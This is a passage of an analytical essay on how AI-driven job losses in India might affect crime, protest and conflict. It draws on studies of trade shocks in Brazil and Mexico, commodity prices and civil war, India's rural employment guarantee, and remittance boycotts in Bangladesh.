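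Breman made a similar argument about the violence in Ahmedabad in 2002. If it also applies to job loss from AI, displaced Indian workers might support whichever party promised to reserve the remaining jobs for their own caste, religion or state, rather than unite behind a demand for unemployment benefit. We can't infer how likely this is from the American results, because India has many more parties and different social divisions.

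### Job loss and murder in Brazil and Mexico

*Economic Shocks and Crime* (Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea, 2018) found that after Brazil cut tariffs, violent crime rose more in regions whose industries lost more protection. The cuts also affected public spending, which might itself have changed crime, but the paper attributes 75 to 93 per cent of the effect on crime to the labour market.

The rise in crime faded over the same long period in which people without work moved into informal jobs, even though average earnings in the hard-hit regions did not recover. This pattern fits the opportunity-cost theory and suggests that crime depends more on whether people have work than on how well it pays. It is probably the best evidence that informal work protects society as well as individual families.

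Mexican factories lost business in the United States to Chinese competitors. *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima, 2018) compares 520 urban municipalities between 2007 and 2010, using their mix of industries to predict which would lose the most. Where the fall in factory jobs was larger by about 5 per cent of the non-farm workforce, the annual rate of drug-related homicides rose by an extra 5.4 per 100,000 people. The average rise across all the municipalities was 15 per 100,000.

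That estimate is only marginally significant. Job loss had no measurable effect on killings in the roughly one quarter of municipalities that had no drug gangs to begin with. In those with a major trafficking organisation, the effect was an imprecisely estimated 30 or so killings per 100,000, and cocaine seizures also rose. Dell and colleagues think that unemployment made it cheaper for traffickers to hire local lookouts, which made the routes through those towns more profitable and more worth fighting over. They found little sign that the towns hit by job loss had already been growing more violent over the previous 15 years.

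Trade can increase violence without putting anyone out of work. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026) found that homicides along drug routes in Mexico rose by 2.1 per 100,000 after the country's 1994 trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Easier access to the border made trafficking more profitable, and changes in workers' other opportunities did not explain the increase. A rising murder rate after an economic change is therefore poor evidence of job loss unless researchers can trace the rise to it.

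Unemployment and violence also affected Mexican elections less than one might expect. People in states that lost jobs became less likely to believe that politicians improved their lives. But municipalities that lost jobs were no more likely to replace the mayor's party.

The effect on killings seemed larger when the lost jobs had belonged to young men with little schooling, at about 12 per 100,000 compared with 5 for other workers. A dismissed clerk in his forties is unlikely to join a gang. But if he takes up day labour, he may lower the earnings of younger men who are more likely to join. Even that might have little effect on violence in an Indian city without a large criminal employer, as in the Mexican towns without gangs.

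### Do falls in income start wars?

The evidence that economic shocks cause civil war is mixed. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) examined countries that depend on exporting goods such as coffee or copper. World prices for these goods usually change for reasons that have little to do with politics in any one exporting country, so they provide a natural experiment. They found that price shocks had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the shocks were large and the countries were at high risk. Rising prices made existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly.

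In a working paper with the same title, Bazzi and Blattman (2011) also argued that earlier research had probably been distorted by errors and by publication bias, the tendency of striking results to get published more easily than dull ones. Starting a war may be harder than escalating one, because an unemployed man can join an existing armed group but few could found one.

Later work suggests that this average combines opposite effects. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 natural experiments and also found no overall effect of prices, but higher farm prices reduced conflict while higher oil prices increased it. Farming employs many people, so higher prices give potential fighters a reason to stay at work. Higher oil prices make oilfields more valuable to capture but create few jobs. Blair and colleagues tested for publication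 bias and found no sign of it.

Bazzi and Blattman's result remained an exception for farm prices, and Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traces it to how they averaged prices. Suppose a country exports equal values of coffee and copper, priced at 100 and 200, so its average export price is 150. Political trouble then disrupts the coffee harvest, and copper's share of exports rises to 80 per cent. An average using the new shares rises to 180, though neither price has changed. Bazzi and Blattman used shares from two to four years earlier, but even these can be distorted, because trouble can disrupt exports well before a war begins.

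Ciccone used the same data on 118 countries from 1957 to 2007 but kept export shares fixed, and found that a typical rise in farm prices cut the risk of a new civil war by about 30 per cent. The correction is persuasive because, with fixed shares, the weighted average changes only when prices change. Some of Bazzi and Blattman's scepticism still applies to AI, since civil war is rare and a drop in coffee prices hurts far more poor people than the loss of office jobs would.

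Like oil, AI can raise a country's output while employing fewer people. The threshing machine also did this, increasing landowners' profits while reducing labourers' share of the income. But rebels can seize an oilfield, whereas the profits from AI in India would go largely to foreign suppliers and to firms whose main assets are software and staff, which are harder to seize. The comparison with oil is therefore more useful for predicting resentment over who gains than for predicting armed conflict.

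### How public works affected India's Maoist conflict

If falling incomes encourage violence, reliable public support should reduce it. Researchers tested this by studying how India's rural employment guarantee affected the Maoist insurgency, an armed rebellion in some of the country's poorest rural districts.

In *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, Fetzer (2020) argues that the guarantee worked as insurance. Before it began, violence increased when a poor monsoon cut farm output and wages. Once it was in place, villagers could turn to public works when farm work was scarce, and the link between bad rainfall and conflict weakened. The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance* reports Fetzer's estimate that conflict was 30 to 50 per cent lower in districts with the guarantee, an effect that appeared only after two years.

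Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur (2014), in *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?*, also found a large long-run fall in violence. They built their own record of attacks from local-language newspapers, which should catch incidents that national papers miss. Nearly all of the fall came in districts whose local governments were already able to run the programme and provide the work it guaranteed by law.

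Khanna and Zimmermann, in *Fighting Maoist violence with promises*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that violence rose in the short run. The government introduced the scheme in poorer districts first, so the researchers compared districts that only just qualified for an early start with those that only just missed it. Police launched more attacks, and insurgents attacked more civilians. Khanna and Zimmermann argue that villagers who expected to benefit from the state gave the police more information, and the insurgents retaliated.

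These findings are compatible if violence rose during the first months and fell later, as Fetzer's two-year delay would suggest. They still differ on why the scheme mattered: Fetzer argues that it protected incomes, while Khanna and Zimmermann argue that it changed which side villagers supported. Both could be true, but the difference matters for AI-driven job loss. The promise of help might be enough to calm a district if the benefit works by winning people's cooperation, but a benefit that works as insurance has to keep paying when many people claim it at once. Under the scheme's new funding formula, central money no longer rises automatically with demand, which could weaken the protection Fetzer measured.

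The results are also about farm labourers in areas where an insurgency was already under way. They support the idea that public help can reduce violence, but they provide much less evidence about whether unemployment benefit would prevent protests by office workers in Pune.

### Do remittances calm politics or pay for protest?

Money from abroad can ease the hardship that makes people angry. It can also make people bolder, because a family that lives on a son's wages from Dubai has less to fear from an official who threatens to withdraw its benefits.

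*Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright, 2018) found that remittances increased protest in undemocratic countries. Across eight African countries, in areas that supported the opposition, people who received remittances were more likely to protest than people who did not. This was not the case in areas that supported the government, which fits the idea that money helps people act on opinions they already hold. Research cited in *How do the Global South Diasporas Mobilize for Transnational Political Change?* (Das, Prio and colleagues, 2026) suggests that small transfers dampen protest while large ones encourage it.

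Migrants can also put pressure on a government by withholding remittances. Bangladeshi student protests in July 2024 against quotas in government jobs grew into an uprising that toppled the government. Das and colleagues interviewed Bangladeshis in North America, Europe and the Middle East who had joined a remittance boycott in support of the movement. Participants organised the boycott online while the government monitored its critics and at one point shut down the internet nationwide.

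During the boycott, some migrants stopped sending money home, but others switched from banks to *hundi*, an informal transfer system. A worker in Dubai gives dirhams to a broker there, and the broker's partner in Bangladesh pays the family in local currency, so the dirhams never reach the country's banks. This kind of boycott can deprive a government of foreign currency without greatly reducing families' incomes. It also makes official remittance figures fall by more than those incomes do.

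Interviews with participants can show how they organised the boycott, but not how much it contributed to the government's fall. Indians abroad have done something similar on a smaller scale. According to Das and colleagues, supporters in Canada and the United States helped coordinate fundraising and publicity for the Indian farmers' protests of 2020–21.

Nepal shows that remittances don't always prevent unrest. They are worth about a quarter of its GDP or more, and huge numbers of young Nepalis leave to work abroad. Yet in September 2025, young people's protests against corruption and a ban on social media brought down the government within days. Nepal might have had even more unrest without the money, so this case can't settle whether remittances reduce unrest. Labourers who could leave for a nearby town seem to have rioted less in 1830, but emigration evidently didn't protect Nepal's government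 in the same way.

If Indian professionals abroad lost their jobs to AI, their families would have more reason to be angry but less money to act on that anger. The job losses could therefore increase or reduce protest, but they would much more predictably increase hardship.

### Jobless graduates and displaced manual workers

The rioters of 1830 were labourers and craftsmen, and the Mexican traffickers mostly wanted young men with little education, so neither case is a good guide to what graduates would do.

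Bangladesh may be a better comparison for India, since its uprising began with students who wanted a fair chance at government jobs. Many Indian graduates are also waiting for government posts. Their complaint is with the state, because it sets the exams, the quotas and the number of posts. They also sit the same exams and get their results on the same day, which makes them easier to organise than clerks whose employers dismiss them one at a time.

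Family support may also affect the two groups differently. A graduate whose parents feed and house him has time to protest, whereas a dismissed clerk with rent to pay must find work. But a graduate who still hopes for a government post may avoid anything that could give him a criminal record. Graduates therefore seem more likely to protest or change their votes than to join a gang, while displaced manual workers may be more open to crime where gangs are recruiting. This is an inference from a few very different cases.

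AI could bring graduates into conflict with the state even if the government laid nobody off. When TCS and Wipro hire fewer people from colleges, more graduates will compete for the same government jobs. A dispute over a quota or a leaked exam paper would then affect more people with few alternatives. Politicians and researchers might easily conclude that the resulting protest had nothing to do with AI, even though software companies had caused much of the shortage of jobs.

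### Does family support buy time or hide distress?

If families can keep displaced workers housed and fed for a year or two, the government has time to create benefits, retrain people or expand public works. The opposing argument is that family support hides how many people need help, so a government that sees low unemployment and few protests does nothing until the families run out of money.

Both arguments can be right, depending on how soon the government notices the problem. Suppose relatives can support displaced workers for 24 months, and a new public benefit takes 15 months to set up. If the government notices the problem after three months, help arrives in month 18, while relatives can still provide support. If that support hides the problem for a year, help arrives in month 27, three months after the support runs out.

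If families could provide only six months' support, but the distress was obvious after one month, the benefit would arrive in month 16, leaving people without help for ten months. Family support still does more good than harm in this example, even when it hides the problem for a year. An extra month of support lengthens the gap only if it delays the benefit by more than a month.

The delay could also make the problem bigger. If employers keep replacing workers while the government waits, a benefit designed for one million people may have to support three million by the time it starts. Relatives will have spent their savings, so they will be less able to make up for a benefit that pays too little.

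Past unrest gives some support to the argument that informal safety nets give governments time to respond to job loss. English labourers rioted less over machines where they had other land or work, and the rise in crime that followed job losses in Brazil faded as people found informal jobs. In both cases, an alternative source of income appears to have prevented some of the harm. Neither study measured whether the government used the calmer period well.

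Hidden distress is also a concern in India. A dismissed clerk who takes up day labour may not be counted as unemployed, and a graduate whom nobody hires doesn't appear in any count of layoffs. In 2020, by contrast, the government had closed the workplaces itself, so it must have known that people had lost their income.

But visible distress doesn't guarantee help either. Ahmedabad's mill closures were hard to overlook, yet most of the dismissed workers never got the compensation they were owed. In England, the army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Parliament widened the vote in 1832 but made poor relief harsher two years later. The argument about hidden distress assumes that a government would act if it knew, but that depends on whether it needs displaced people's votes or fears their allies.

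No study in either country tested whether support from relatives makes a government slower to respond to job loss. Even so, relying on unrest as the warning signal would be a mistake, because unrest comes late and may be about something else by then. Provident-fund records could reveal that a clerk in formal employment had lost his job as early as the month his employer stopped contributing, even if relatives were supporting him.
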